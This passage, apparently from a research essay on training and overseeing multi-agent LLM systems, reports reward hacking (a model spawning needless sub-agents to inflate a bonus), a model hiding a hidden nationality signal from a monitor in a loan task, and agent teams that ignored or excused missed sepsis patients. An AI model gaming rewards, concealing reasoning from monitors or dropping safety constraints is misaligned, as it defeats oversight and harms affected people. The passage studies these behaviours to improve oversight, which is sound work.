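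Ought likewise concedes that training a whole system toward one measure can almost always improve that measure. The components then gradually lose their separate meanings, so a developer can no longer judge them separately. But Recursive Agent Optimization's results in the crafting game showed that a local score doesn't always reduce performance.

A model can also exploit a local score. Gandhi and colleagues tried a version of their delegation bonus that used the number of sub-agents that succeeded instead of the share that succeeded. The model started more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate fell sharply after step 40.

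MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and a sub-call that counts as one step might run dozens of searches before it returns. If the model is rewarded only for returning a date and a plausible source, it could learn to invent both. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, which may require dividing a long sub-call into several episodes.

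The approval must not depend too much on actual results. In the loan task, a forecaster might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and approve the rewriting for that reason. In LEAD-RL, a judge rates the sub-agent separately, but the rating adjusts an advantage that comes from the main agent's result, so the sub-agent's incentivized episode still extends to the final answer.

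### Keeping a record of every piece

Someone who reads only the main thread misses most of the searches, mistakes and abandoned ideas, especially after training like FoldGRPO's, which keeps the main thread short.

A record for oversight has to include every piece of the run and show which call started which, what instruction and inherited text each call received, and where its message went. For a recursive language model, it also has to include the Python variables, because the final answer can contain text that never appeared in the main thread's context. To understand what training encouraged, developers need to know which pieces were used in the update and what advantage each one received.

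Even a complete record may not reveal a hidden signal. The loan monitor read everything the model wrote and missed the differences in tone. The researchers exposed them by changing the nationality and comparing the results. An overseer could test a return message in a similar way by changing a detail in A's sources that shouldn't matter, rerunning A and checking whether the main thread's decision changes.

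Using a monitor's verdict as a reward can also lead a model to hide its reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues advise against combining the verdict with rewards from the whole attempt unless developers can tolerate this. FoldGRPO combines the two through its out-of-scope penalty. However, the loan experiment doesn't show that the monitor caused the hiding, because the model still hid nationality when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it instead of penalizing them.

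### Why teams can act less safely

Dividing work between contexts can affect safety even without further training. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 business and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical guidelines less well. In the transcripts, sub-agents seemed to focus on narrow problems and drop constraints that applied to the whole task.

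Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in more detail in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 cases, the minimum for the safety goal, would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

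In one comparison, either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, each in its own context. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a news recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, so a model's result on one task didn't predict its result on another.

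Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Another model had to read every agent's transcript to find these behaviors. The manager's record alone would not have been enough to find them.

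The next table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team and adjusted for differences between models. The last column estimates how much of that gain came from testing the program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Share explained by these behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
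| Team with group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both specification and lead | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The written specification seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts instead. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and the gain from group chat could be due to chance. The percentages in the last column come from statistical associations, so they don't prove that the behaviors caused the gains. On the recommendation task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

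The experiment tested how to arrange agents, using Claude models that had already finished training. It didn't vary whether training gave them separate rewards or a shared one, so it can't show which kind of reward produces safer teams.

Local rewards could make diffusion of responsibility worse. A programmer agent rewarded only for its own module gains nothing by testing the complete system, and a penalty for leaving its assignment would discourage it from doing so. A shared reward could encourage this testing, but only if the final score measures safety. Developers who want short episodes could instead make testing the complete system a separate assignment, with a local reward for finding failures.
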